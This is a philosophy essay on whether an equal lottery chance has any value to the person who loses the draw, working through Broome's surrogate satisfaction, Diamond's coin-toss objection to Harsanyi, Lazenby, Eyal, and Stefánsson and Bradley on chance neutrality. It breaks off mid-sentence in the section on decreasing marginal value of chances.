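# Whether a fair chance is worth anything to someone who ends up harmed

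## The question and the terms it needs

Two patients will die without a new kidney, and the hospital has only one. They are equally ill, have waited equally long, and would benefit equally from the operation. The doctors toss a coin. Afterwards they tell the patient who lost that she had a fair chance, meaning that she was as likely to get the kidney as the other patient, who had an equal claim to it. She may well ask what the chance gave her, since she will die just as she would have if the doctors had given the other patient the kidney without tossing a coin.

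Moral philosophers and decision theorists have worked on her question, or on questions close to it, for about forty years. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires an allocator to choose among candidates at random. He argued that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, gives an inadequate answer. One patient lives and one dies whether or not anybody tosses a coin, so total well-being is the same, yet many people feel that the toss matters.

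Draws of this kind are fairly common in public life outside hospitals, and most of the people in them lose. Hersch and Rowe report in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* that the United States gives out up to 50,000 immigrant visas a year by lottery and that around thirteen million people applied in 2020, or roughly 260 applicants for each visa. The English city of Brighton and Hove met considerable public outcry when it used a lottery to allocate school places. Saunders starts from that case in *The Equality of Lotteries* to defend drawing lots.

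### Where "let them eat chances" comes from

The title of the philosopher David Wasserman's article *Let them Eat Chances* (1996) plays on "let them eat cake", Marie Antoinette's legendary reply on hearing that the poor had no bread. The allusion implies an argument about what a chance is worth. Two hungry people can divide a loaf and have half each, but if they draw lots for it, one gets the whole loaf and the other has nothing to eat, despite having had a 50 percent chance of winning.

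Wasserman asked sarcastically whether an expectation, if it really is a good, becomes more valuable the longer its owner holds it. A lottery enthusiast took the question seriously and answered yes in *Strictly Eating Chances* (2017), a post on the blog Equality by Lot. The post proposes that a city draw a quarter of its school places each week for four weeks, so that families who have not yet won can keep hoping and get used to the thought of missing out. It also cites the millions of people who buy lottery tickets even though the average ticket loses money.

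Hope is a good while it lasts, but it comes from believing that one has a chance. A family whose application the school had secretly thrown away would have the same hope for the same four weeks. The example of the ticket buyers doesn't help much either, because they pay before the draw, and almost nobody pays for a ticket that has already lost. The kidney patient is asking about a chance that has already been lost.

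### Four things a chance might be

People who say that the chance was worth something to her can mean quite different things.

They may mean that having the chance made her life go better, much as a month without pain would have.

Or they may mean that the chance satisfied part of her claim. A claim is a reason, owed to a person, to give her a good. A medical school might have excellent reasons for wanting the kidney, but unlike the two patients, it has no claim to it. On this reading the chance resembles part payment of a debt, which can matter to a creditor even when it makes her no happier.

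A chance might also be a sign of equal respect. Tossing the coin shows that the doctors give her life as much weight as the other patient's. The value then lies in what the doctors did and why, and the probability of one half is mostly evidence of their attitude.

Finally, the chance might be a reason for her to accept the result, though not something she can enjoy or own. Such a reason bears on whether she has a complaint, meaning an objection she can make on her own behalf to how the doctors treated her.

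A chance can be one of these without being the others. Suppose a shop raffles a car and fills in the leftover tickets with names from the phone book, including Maria's. She loses and never hears about it. If having a chance is a benefit, Maria had that benefit until the draw. But the ticket satisfied no part of any claim of hers, because she had no claim to the car. The shopkeeper expressed no view of her standing by picking her name from the phone book. And she hardly needs a reason to accept the result of a draw in which nobody owed her a place.

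The kidney draw may be the opposite case, giving the patient respect and a reason to accept the result but no benefit. So even a very good argument that the chance did nothing for her life would leave open whether she has a complaint. In Broome's own theory, fair treatment need not benefit anyone. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount of a good, even if that amount is nothing. By that standard, a hospital that threw the kidney away would treat both patients perfectly fairly while benefiting neither. The standard requires only that equal claims be satisfied equally, so any reason to satisfy them at all has to come from something else.

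### Before the result and after it

To judge a choice ex ante is to judge it by people's prospects before anyone knows the result. To judge it ex post is to judge it by the results themselves. Say that the kidney would give either patient ten more years. Before the toss each of them can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 years,

and so ex ante the two are equal. Ex post one has ten years and the other has none. Nobody ever lives the five years. Someone who compares prospects will find the toss much fairer than a direct choice of one patient, and someone who compares only results will find the same ten and zero in both. The loser asks her question ex post, which is why it is awkward to answer her with a fact about her prospects.

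People usually value a chance because they value the outcome it might bring. This is the chance's instrumental value. In an example from Hersch and Rowe, Ann needs a medicine that the pharmacist has run out of, and the pharmacist offers her a ticket that gives her a 90 percent chance of getting some later that day. Buying the ticket would be rational, at least at some prices. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, trace such value to two relations between a chance and its outcome. Improving the chance makes the outcome more likely, and learning that the chance is better than one thought is a reason to be more confident that the outcome will occur.

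If this is the only value a chance ever has, then the view Stefánsson and Bradley call chance instrumentalism is correct. That view implies chance neutrality, the thesis that once an outcome is settled, how likely it had been makes no difference to its value. On this view, once evening comes and Ann either has the medicine or doesn't, it no longer matters that her chance was 90 percent. A chance has non-instrumental value for a person if it matters to that person in some way beyond its usefulness for getting the outcome. This is a fairly modest idea, since it does not require that chances be valuable to everybody or that their value be unrelated to the goods they are chances of.

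The word "chance" can mean two things. Epistemic probability is how likely an outcome is on the evidence someone has, and objective chance is how likely it is given everything that could be known at the time. Before a fair coin toss, the epistemic probability of heads is one half for the people in the room. The objective chance is also one half, because nobody can measure a good toss closely enough to predict it. If the coin then lands and someone covers it with a cup before anyone looks, the epistemic probability of heads is still one half. But the objective chance is now either one or zero, since anyone could find out by lifting the cup.

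A strict determinist will say that even while a coin is in the air, its objective chance of landing heads is either 0 or 1, because the laws of physics already fix how it will land. Defining objective chance in terms of what people could find out weakens this objection, though not everyone accepts that definition.

Doctors who used the coin under the cup would give both patients the same odds on the evidence as doctors who tossed a fresh one, and would be just as unable to favour anyone. But the loser could say that by the time they turned to the coin she had no chance at all, only ignorance of how it had landed. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, thinks it implausible that leaving people ignorant of their prospects could even partly satisfy a claim. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference gives her a complaint.

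### Drawing lots and creating a risk

An allocator who draws lots faces a shortage. Hersch and Rowe distinguish shortages from bottlenecks such as a supermarket queue, where everyone reaches the till eventually. Each person in the queue is already certain to be served, so only waiting time can be shared out. When a hospital has one kidney for two patients, it can still divide the chance of receiving the kidney between them.

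The case is different when a government approves a dam that will bring cheap power to a whole region but has a small probability of bursting and drowning some of the people who live below it. Philosophers call this a social risk, meaning a risk of harm that a policy or activity places on many people for the sake of expected benefits. The people below may all run the same risk, and if the dam bursts, somebody may tell the survivors that they too had a fair chance.

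The kidney case does not settle the dam case, because somebody had to go without a kidney and the lottery only decided who, whereas the builder of a dam exposes people to a harm they might otherwise have escaped. Even if the patient who lost has no complaint left after being given an equal chance, the flood victim can still object to having been put at risk.

The cases also differ in their probabilities. In the kidney draw, exactly one patient will lose, so one patient's chance of living is the other's chance of dying. Henning contrasts this with a case in which two sick people need a drug, and each of the 100 available units adds one percentage point to a patient's chance of a cure. If the doctor gives them 50 units each, there is a 25 percent probability that both recover and the same probability that neither does. The dam is like the drug case in that the number of losers isn't fixed beforehand,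 and there may be none.

Consent complicates the comparison further. Katz (1990), in *The Assumption of Risk Argument*, begins with someone who buys a lottery ticket, loses, and is sorry but would not think of complaining. He then asks why people feel entitled to complain in certain other cases. The ticket buyer differs from both of the losers above because she chose to play and nobody owed her the prize. The kidney patient has a claim and may never have agreed to the coin toss, and the family below the dam may have had no say at all.

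The two kinds of case also differ over compensation. It would be odd for the patient to demand damages from a hospital that had only one kidney and tossed a fair coin to allocate it. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of what makes risky but useful activities permissible.

### Who gives which answer

Broome holds that the chance goes some way towards satisfying the patient's claim, and calls what she receives "surrogate satisfaction". Saunders also treats an equal chance as a surrogate for an equal claim, but in a sentence Henning quotes, he goes further and says that the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. Hersch and Rowe call chances a secondary good, second-best to the thing itself. In *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims* (2015), Vong criticises Broome's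 account and gives each claimant two types of claim, one to the benefit and one about the procedure.

Henning denies that the patient received any such good. He thinks that chances matter only as weights in calculating how much a procedure can be expected to benefit someone, and that her chance fell to zero when the coin landed. He cites Caspar Hare's remark that a person who dies is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living.

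Others think a fair chance matters because of how the allocator decides. Wasserman emphasizes impartial treatment. Peter Stone, whom Henning also quotes, thinks a lottery is needed when keeping bad reasons out of a decision is important. On this view, the coin protected the patient from any prejudices her doctors may have had.

Stefánsson and Bradley argue that a rational person can care about having had a chance even after losing, and even without wanting the prize. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* defends the related hypothesis that chances have diminishing marginal value. If so, raising one patient's chance from zero to a half adds more value than raising the other's from a half to certainty. This would help explain why giving two patients a half-chance each can seem better than giving one certainty and the other no chance.

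Spiekermann (2021) argues that the loser needs a reason to accept the outcome, and that equal prospects alone do not provide one. It must also be true that the result could easily have gone the other way, with her as the winner. Ordinary lotteries meet this condition, but many draws that rely only on someone not knowing a fact that is already fixed do not.

The dispute over social risk is mostly among contractualists, who think that an act is right if it can be justified to each person affected, taken one by one. Ex ante contractualists base that justification on each person's prospects before the risk was taken, while ex post contractualists give weight to the harm that victims actually suffer. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices ought to receive reasonable compensation. If the victims'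 good prospects had fully justified the risk to them, it is hard to say what the compensation would be for.

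## Tossing a coin for one kidney

The kidney case comes from an objection to an argument for utilitarianism. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that society should rank policies by a weighted sum of people's well-being. He derived this from two assumptions. The first is that individuals and society should both judge a risky option by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The second is that society should be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, replied with an example in which a government can give one indivisible good to either of two identical people, A and B.

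The good here is the kidney. The result (1, 0) means that A gets it and B goes without, and (0, 1) means the reverse. The doctors can give the kidney to A outright, or toss a fair coin and give it to A on heads and to B on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss the coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Diamond held that the toss is better because it gives B a "fair shake", whereas the outright gift gives her no chance at all.

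### The argument against the toss

If the coin lands heads, A gets the kidney and B dies, just as if the doctors had given A the kidney without a toss. If it lands tails, B lives and A dies, but neither result is better than the other because the two patients are alike in every way that matters. So however the coin lands, the result is no better than if the doctors had simply given A the kidney. It seems to follow that the toss cannot be better overall.

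The last step relies on State Dominance, which Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) state roughly as follows in *Fairness and risk attitudes*: if one option's result is at least as good as another's in every state of the world, the first option is at least as good overall. In the table, each option's result is at least as good as the other's in every state, so the two options are equally good.

The losing patient's question arises in the heads column, where B has 0 after both the toss and the gift. Nothing in the table records that she might have won the toss. An egalitarian who dislikes the gap between A's 1 and B's 0 faces the same problem as someone who adds up well-being, because the gap is the same size in all four cells. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that no theory can favour the toss if it values each result without regard to how likely it was and only then combines those values.

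Somebody who still prefers the toss can reject State Dominance or can deny that the table describes the results fully.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, take the first course. They let society judge people's prospects directly, and use a formula that rewards equality between them. A simple case is to multiply the two patients' expected utilities instead of adding them:

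- Adding gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the gift and ½ + ½ = 1 for the toss.
- Multiplying gives 1 × 0 = 0 for the gift and ½ × ½ = ¼ for the toss.

A lopsided draw with odds of one third and two thirds scores 2/9, slightly less than the fair coin's ¼. So valuing an equal chance is coherent. But the ¼ measures the value of the doctors' policy before the toss, and B could accept the calculation and still ask what the fair chance gives her now.

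### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi did not think that lotteries made an allocation fairer. He also argued that even if random selection were valuable, nobody would need to arrange it, because accidents of birth and life history had already supplied it. Epstein and Segal quote him asking why an official draw should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If the doctors gave A the kidney because his file happened to be on top of the pile, Harsanyi could say that B had already had a chance through the accidents that determined the order of the files.

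One of his examples is a policy of using genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes at random. Hardly anyone would think this morally better than leaving the genes as they are. Epstein and Segal agree, and say their view explains why, since genes were already distributed by a natural lottery and a second lottery adds nothing. They go further with an imagined case in which transplants are free of risk and cost, and whenever somebody's organ fails, the state picks a person at random and forces the two to swap. A utilitarian of Harsanyi's kind would be indifferent between this policy and leaving people with the organs they have. Epstein and Segal think the swap is worse, because after the natural lottery people no longer have equal rights to healthy organs.

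The verdict on the swap is surely right, but the explanation is doubtful. A healthy person can object that the kidney is hers, and this objection would be just as good if nature had never given anyone an equal chance. The explanation also applies too widely. Someone born with a kidney disease could be told that he too had a fair chance, before his conception, of being born without it. If that chance counted as compensation, nearly everyone who is badly off would already have received some. Epstein and Segal's model does not specify when to start counting chances, so we cannot use it to determine whether B had hers before she reached the hospital.

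Another objection is that someone who favors fair draws would never stop drawing. After the first toss, the doctors still have one kidney and two dying patients, so if a toss was best before, it should be best again. Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss has changed the patients' claims. If the doctors planned to toss again only when A won, A's overall chance would be a quarter and B's three quarters. If they planned to toss again whoever won, the first toss would decide nothing.

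This answer has a disadvantage for the loser, as one of their own examples shows. Two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and have two units of money to share. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and a second adds only 1. Society multiplies expected utilities, as before. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects ½ × 12 + ½ × 2 = 7, for a score of 49. Promising all the money to the loser would give each an expected 6.5, for a score of 42.25.

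Once the coin has landed, the winner has 12 and the loser will have 2 under the plan, for a score of 24. Giving the loser both units of money would leave the winner with 10 and the loser with 3, for a score of 30. A government that started afresh would give her the money. Epstein and Segal want it to keep to the plan, so they give people less weight afterwards if they would have done better had the coin landed the other way. The loser gets one unit of money instead of two because she might have been healthy. Her lost chance does count as partial compensation here, but to her disadvantage, because it reduces what she can ask for next. Epstein and Segal defend this on the grounds that the process should be respected and that a decision-maker who reopened its decisions would lose credibility. Those may be good reasons for keeping to the plan, but both could hold even if she has nothing left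 from the chance.

### Putting the unfairness into the outcome

Broome answers the argument from State Dominance by keeping the principle and correcting the table. B dies whether she loses a fair toss or the kidney is given outright to A, but in the second case she also suffers an unfairness, because her claim was as strong as his and got no chance. A table that records 0 for both results omits that unfairness.

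| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to A | A lives; B dies, having had no chance | A lives; B dies, having had no chance |
| Toss the coin | A lives; B dies after a fair draw | B lives; A dies after a fair draw |

If the unfairness is as bad as losing some fraction *f* of the value of a life, the gift now scores 1 − *f* in both columns and the toss scores 1, so State Dominance supports the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson compare counting the unfairness this way to distinguishing a good obtained honestly from the same good obtained dishonestly. They add that if the harm of unfair treatment counts as part of a person's well-being, preferring the toss is even formally consistent with utilitarianism.

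The size of *f* affects what the doctors should do. If the toss delays the operation and lowers the winner's probability of survival from 100 percent to 99, the toss is worth 0.99 and the gift is worth 1 − *f*. The doctors should then toss only if *f* is greater than 0.01. Someone who says that the unfairness is real but would not accept this delay to avoid it must think that *f* is at most 0.01.

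In this version of the table, the losing patient gains from the toss by escaping a wrong. That partly answers her question, but it's an odd benefit. If the doctors gave A the kidney and lied to her about having tossed a coin, she would be wronged without noticing any difference. Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that redescription alone settles the matter, since it may lead to contradictions. Redescription also assumes that having no chance was unfair to her, which Harsanyi denied. Broome needs a separate argument for that unfairness, and his idea of surrogate satisfaction is meant to provide it.

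### What the losing patient received

Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either of them fails this test. But in a 1990 passage that Henning quotes, Broome says that "a sort of partial equality in satisfaction can be achieved" by giving each person an equal chance.

Broome recognises that lotteries have practical advantages, but he thinks none of them is what makes a lottery fair. *The Fairness of Lotteries* (Veldhuijzen, 2022), a bachelor's thesis on Broome's theory, lists these advantages, one of which is that candidates may find it easier to accept losing a draw than being judged less deserving.

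It is harder to say what the surrogate is. It can't be half a kidney, and Henning argues that it can't be anything half as good as one either, because someone who is only "half saved" is not saved. Decision theorists may assign half the utility of survival to an even chance of surviving, but he takes that number to represent the patient's preferences and warns against treating it as an amount of something she has.

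Broome also cannot say that each patient really had a claim to an equal chance, because the toss would then satisfy both claims completely, not partially or by a surrogate. Henning adds that this would explain nothing, because the question was why the doctors owe the patients a chance at all.

The most promising reading comes from Lazenby (2014), who explains in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* that, for Broome, a lottery represents claims in proportion to their strength. If the doctors simply compare claims and pick a winner, the losing claim gets no satisfaction. In a fair toss, B's claim helps determine the outcome, since it would have prevailed on tails. On this reading, the doctors responded to her claim in a way that could have saved her, which is more than nothing, but their response need not have improved her life.

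Henning's objections are strongest against anyone who also holds that a fair chance is an improvement. Suppose that a rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name he wrote on a piece of paper earlier, and B thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the name is hers. If she cares only about survival, she should hope that he uses the paper. But if a chance in a fair draw were a further good beyond the prospect of survival, it might be worth more to her than the percentage point she would lose, and she ought to hope for the coin. Henning calls this possibility nonsense, because B would be counting the 50 percent twice, once as her prospect of survival and again as a separate good.

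He also imagines that, after B has lost, the authorities offer to annul the draw and hold another in which her chance would be lower. Accepting would mean that she never really had a 50 percent chance, because a lottery gives someone a chance only if its result is binding. She would obviously still accept, giving up whatever she got from the fair toss for a one-in-a-hundred chance of living, or even one in a thousand.

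Broome can grant both preferences. B wants to live, and only a chance that is still open could save her. Her willingness to trade shows that the surrogate is worth very little to her compared with survival, but not that the doctors owed her no toss. A, who won, would also have a strong complaint if the toss were annulled. Henning anticipates this kind of reply and points out that Broome's surrogate is supposed to answer a claim to be saved, so it should be tested against B's interest in being saved. His argument seems stronger here. A substitute for a kidney should do at least some of what a kidney does, and after the toss this one does none of it. Broome's defender can still hold that a claim deserves a hearing, but "satisfaction" means more than a hearing.

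### If a second kidney arrives

Lazenby thinks the loser has received something. To test this, he asks whether we have a reason to give the next chance to somebody else if one person has already had a chance.

Suppose B loses the toss, but before she dies a second kidney arrives, along with a new patient, C, who is exactly as ill as B and has never taken part in a draw. If the first toss partly satisfied B's claim, C should have the better chance this time. One way to decide how much better is to equalise everyone's overall chance across both draws. Let *p* be B's chance in the second draw. Before the first toss, A and B each had an overall chance of ½ + ½*p*, and C has a chance of 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one third, so B would get a one in three chance in the second draw and C two in three, giving all three patients an overall chance of two thirds.

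Lazenby argues that past chances should matter in roughly this way. He thinks this counts against Wasserman's view that lotteries only express people's equal status, because on that view a failed chance does not by itself count as something a person has had.

It's hard to imagine giving B this explanation. She is as close to death as C but has half his chance of avoiding it, because of a coin toss that did nothing for her. If the toss had fully satisfied her claim, she would be left out of the second draw, which is worse. Some people may also think an earlier loss is a reason for better odds. If a school gave last year's losers two tickets in this year's draw, many parents would think that fair. The test still makes the disagreement precise, because anyone who tells B that her first chance partly satisfied her claim should be willing to reduce her claim by that amount in the next draw.

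### How much a chance can outweigh

Lazenby's main objection to Broome concerns the weight of surrogate satisfaction. Broome thinks the fairness that a lottery adds can be weighed against the fairness of the final result, and can outweigh it. Lazenby thinks the fairness that a lottery adds should matter only when choosing between options whose results are equally fair.

In the original kidney case, Broome and Lazenby both favour tossing a coin, since the claims are equal. They disagree when one claim is slightly stronger. If the ratio of A's claim to B's is 51 to 49, Broome's theory allows for a weighted lottery that gives B a 49 percent chance, and this may be fairer than giving A the kidney directly. Lazenby would give it to A. He observes that, judged by results alone, the lottery is less fair in expectation because it may give the kidney to the patient with the weaker claim.

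Broome can reply that Lazenby's ordering makes the loser's treatment depend on differences too small to justify it. Veldhuijzen asks whether it would be fair to favour one patient because that patient's expected gain in healthy life is one day longer. If that day strengthens A's claim, then on Lazenby's view it reduces B's chance of living from even to none. A defender of Lazenby might answer that a day is too little to affect a claim. That would avoid the awkward verdict, but the same problem would arise at whatever threshold the defender chose.

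Broome has a clear answer to the separate worry that he gives chances too much importance in general. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. On this view, someone can be unfairly denied a chance they were owed and still have no case that the decision should have gone differently. This limits how much surrogate satisfaction matters in practice, but it doesn't answer Lazenby's objection, which is about what fairness requires before it is weighed against other goods.

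### Whether fairness applies to chances at all

In *Against Fair Chances*, the bioethicist Nir Eyal rejects the assumption that Broome and Lazenby share. He argues that ideas of fairness do not apply directly to the distribution of prospects and risks. In his view, only "personal outcomes" count as the currency of distributive justice, and equal prospects have no worth in themselves.

Eyal considers whether it is fair to spend a whole HIV budget on prevention and leave patients who are already infected without hope. Some preventive measures, such as male circumcision, are more cost-effective than antiretroviral treatment. People who think that fairness protects those at high risk simply because they are at high risk have a reason to hold some money back for treatment, even if it does less good overall. Eyal denies that fairness gives them this reason. His view implies that tossing a coin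 for the kidney is no fairer in itself than giving it to one patient outright, since one patient lives and one dies in either case.

Broome could accept that only personal outcomes count and reply that being denied a chance is one of them, as in the corrected table. But if any fact about how someone was treated can be part of her outcome, Eyal's thesis rules nothing out. He therefore has to limit outcomes to things like health, income and length of life, and justify that limit. Broome has to show that being denied a chance is bad for B herself.

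Suppose a judge convicts a man without a hearing, but any honest jury would have convicted him on the evidence, and he serves the same sentence he would have served after a trial. Most people would say that the judge wronged him, which suggests that people can have complaints about their treatment even when it makes no difference to their health, income or freedom. But his chance of acquittal would have been close to nil even with a hearing, so the example counts against a strict reading of Eyal's view without supporting the idea that people are owed chances. It fits at least as well with the rival view that a lottery matters only because it keeps the decision impartial. Eyal's word "directly" also leaves room for tossing the coin for other reasons, such as the hope it gives B beforehand.

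### Chances as a secondary good

Hersch and Rowe give the chance a more modest role, as a secondary good to distribute when the primary good is scarce. When there is enough for everyone, each person still has a chance, but it is 1, so nobody has any reason to think about it.

One of their examples of scarcity is a permit to raft the Colorado River through the Grand Canyon. The National Park Service allows 503 private trips a year, and in 2015 it received more than 20,000 applications, about forty for each trip. It can't give every applicant a trip, but it can give each of them the same one-in-forty chance. That is sensible advice for the Park Service, but it is less help in working out what the losing applicants have after the draw.

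Henning compares a chance to a can opener. Several hungry people want a single can of food. The distributor could give everyone an opener and then decide who gets the can, or give one person both the can and an opener. Under the first procedure, each person has good reason to take an opener, because they couldn't open the can without it. Henning says it would be a mean joke to tell those who go hungry that at least they have their very own can opener. He grants that the analogy is imperfect. Still, it shows that something can be worth having, and worth distributing equally, while a procedure is under way, yet be no consolation to the people who end up with nothing else.

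Hersch and Rowe's other secondary good, waiting time, differs from a chance because the person keeps its benefit whatever the outcome. A supermarket customer who waits five minutes instead of twenty still has the extra fifteen minutes whatever happens at the till. The kidney patient's even chance was worth a great deal to her before the coin landed, and she would have been right to fight for it, but she had none of it left to use once the coin came up heads.

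## A coin toss for an unwanted watch

Bob's father receives a watch as a present. He already owns one, so he decides to give the new one to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't particularly want a watch, but he is outraged. His father then decides to toss a coin for it, which satisfies Bob. He thinks going without the watch is far worse if he never had a chance of getting it than if he lost a fair toss.

Stefánsson and Bradley use Bob as a counterexample to chance instrumentalism. The kidney patient may want a chance only because she wants the kidney, but Bob has no use for the watch, so he can't want his chance for the sake of it.

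Bob also violates chance neutrality, because even after the watch has gone to his sibling, he cares how likely he was to get it. An instrumentalist has to be neutral, since they value a chance only for the good it might bring, and the chance adds nothing once that good has come about or failed to.

An instrumentalist can reply that Bob wants his father to treat him as an equal, and that the chance is only a means to that. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the chance is part of the equal treatment, because the father could not provide the one without the other. But it seems that the father could also treat his children equally by selling the watch, and then Bob would have no chance and nothing to be angry about. Or he could roll a die, give the watch to Bob on a one and to the sibling on a two, and otherwise keep it. Bob's chance would drop from a half to a sixth, but it's hard to believe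 that he would be much less satisfied. He seems to care about having as good a chance as his sibling, and hardly at all about the size of that chance.

Their other example is a mountain climber who wants to avoid death and injury but thinks a climb is worth little unless it carries some risk of them. A simulated climb with the same thrills would not satisfy her. When she gets down safely, the risk she ran is part of what made the climb worthwhile, so she values a past chance for its own sake. But she escaped harm, and a climber who falls and breaks her back can hardly console herself with the thought that she might not have fallen.

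### From neutrality to expected utility

The cases of Bob and the climber show at most that some people care about past chances, and those people might be irrational. To find out whether they are, Stefánsson and Bradley prove a theorem about what neutrality commits a person to. Suppose a ticket gives its owner an even chance of a prize she values at 10, and she values getting nothing at 0.

1. The value of the ticket is the average of the values of its possible results, each weighted by her confidence that it will occur if she holds the ticket. This rule comes from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey. The results here are "she wins, having had an even chance" and "she loses, having had an even chance".
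2. Her confidence in each result should equal its objective chance, if she knows that chance and has no inside information, such as a tip from a reliable oracle. David Lewis called this the Principal Principle. So both weights are 0.5.
3. If neutrality holds, winning after an even chance is worth exactly what winning is worth, which is 10, and losing after an even chance is worth 0.

The ticket is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. In general, if a lottery L gives each result Aᵢ a chance αᵢ, then

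V(L) = Σ V(Aᵢ and L) × P(Aᵢ given L) = Σ V(Aᵢ and L) × αᵢ = Σ V(Aᵢ) × αᵢ.

The second equals sign depends on the Principal Principle and the third on neutrality. The conclusion, which Stefánsson and Bradley call Linearity, is that a lottery is worth the sum of its prizes' values, each multiplied by the chance of winning it. Linearity is central to von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

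They think rationality requires the Principal Principle. Someone who knows that one free ticket has a 0.3 chance of winning $100 and another has a 0.2 chance, but is more confident that the second will win, will choose the worse ticket. If rationality also required neutrality, it would therefore require Linearity. So to defend Bob, they only have to show that a rational person may reject Linearity.

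Most people would rather have $30 for certain than an even chance of $100, but this is consistent with Linearity if the first $30 matters more to them than the next $70. Stefánsson and Bradley use a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin to show what such explanations imply. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich she was. Given Linearity, her eleventh extra dollar must be worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the tenth from last of the dollars she already has. She would refuse the bet again if she were $21 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh over the next $21. Her 200th extra dollar is therefore worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39 percent, as much as that tenth-from-last dollar.

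At that rate, extra money soon becomes almost worthless. If someone turns down a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or win $125 whenever she has less than $300,000, and each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, then with $290,000 she must also turn down a 50–50 bet to lose $600 or win $36 billion. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second. Stefánsson and Bradley think it can be rational to refuse the first and accept the second, so they reject Linearity, and with it the claim that rationality requires neutrality.

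This argument's only evidence is how people feel about bets they have not yet taken, so the watch plays no part in it. It also assumes Linearity, the averaging rule in step 1. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects Linearity and lets people give extra weight to a gamble's worse results when they decide whether to take it. On a theory like hers, a cautious person can refuse Rabin's first bet and still be neutral about chances once the coin has landed. Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge that their approach and this family of theories may predict much the same behaviour, so watching people bet is unlikely to decide between them. The argument gives a loser reason to think her chance still counts for something only if she accepts the averaging rule.

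Another way to keep neutrality is Broome's method of including the unfairness in the outcome. "No watch, after fair treatment" and "no watch, after unfair treatment" become different results, and Bob can prefer the first without caring about chances as such. Stefánsson and Bradley object that this satisfies neutrality only formally, since the results differ precisely because Bob had a chance in one and none in the other. They also object that anyone can excuse a violation of any principle by redescribing the results, which would leave the theory of rationality empty. They instead give up neutrality and explicitly include chances among the things a person may care about.

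### A disease that strikes one person in a billion

Giving up neutrality allows past chances to matter, but they can make an outcome seem either better or worse. Stefánsson and Bradley open their article with a patient who learns that she has a lethal condition, and then that it afflicts only one person in a billion. They write that many people feel this is worse news than the condition alone, and much harder to accept.

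Before she fell ill, this patient had an excellent chance of escaping the disease. If a good chance still benefited someone after it failed, she should be a little better off than someone dying of an equally lethal common disease. People who share the reaction that Stefánsson and Bradley describe think she is worse off. In another of their examples, a driver gets home and finds one of his wheels so loose that it could easily have come off on the motorway. If that risk was bad for him even though nothing happened, a past chance can also make a good result worse.

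Some of the reaction to the rare disease may be practical, since a patient might suspect that nobody has developed a treatment for something so uncommon. Stefánsson and Bradley allow for this by applying neutrality only to complete descriptions of what happens, including any treatment. They add that the example counts against neutrality only if the news is harder to accept because it is worse. If someone instead finds the news worse because it is harder to accept, they are suffering from the thought of the odds, and a neutral person can count that suffering like any other.

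Someone who thinks fair chances help losers might answer that the rare disease is a poor comparison, because nobody gave the patient her chance and nobody had a rival claim to good health. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that the value comes from something other than the chance itself. If the same probability comforts someone who loses a fair draw but torments someone with a rare disease, the loser must be comforted by something else about the draw, most likely the way other people treated her.

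### Two half chances against one certainty

A more systematic case for the value of chances rests on decreasing marginal value. A first pair of shoes is worth a great deal to someone who has none, but a fourth adds much less. Several philosophers think the same is true of chances.

The square root is a simple way to model this, because it rises steeply at first and then flattens. For the two patients and one kidney:

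- Tossing a coin gives √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41.
- Giving the kidney to one patient outright gives √1 + √0 = 1.

Bradley argues along these lines in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, treating chances as good for the people who have them. A utilitarian can then favour the toss simply because it produces more good. *The value of chance and the satisfaction of claims* (Nissan-Rozen 2019) combines this idea with Broome's account of competing claims. Stefánsson applies the idea to rescues in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. A mining company can either save one trapped miner who will otherwise die or make the mine safer for 100 others, raising each one's chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent. Either choice saves about one life in expectation. If the value of a chance is the square root of its probability, the rescue adds 1 unit of value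 and the safety work adds about 0.56.

Bradley's evidence comes from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and most people would rather bet on red than on black. Bradley simplifies the urn so that the 60 are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. The chance of drawing red is then known to be one third, while the chance of drawing black is either two thirds or zero, averaging one third. If the first one-third chance of winning is worth more than the second, red is the better bet. If people preferred red because they dislike unknown odds, as the usual explanation holds, they should dislike those odds just as much when betting to avoid a loss. Some experiments found that people then tend to prefer the unknown odds, which Bradley's hypothesis allows. The data on losses are sparse, though, and other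 studies found little preference either way.

All of this concerns what chances are worth before the draw. To see what it gives a loser, suppose that an even chance of the kidney really is worth 0.71 to each patient. By the averaging rule,

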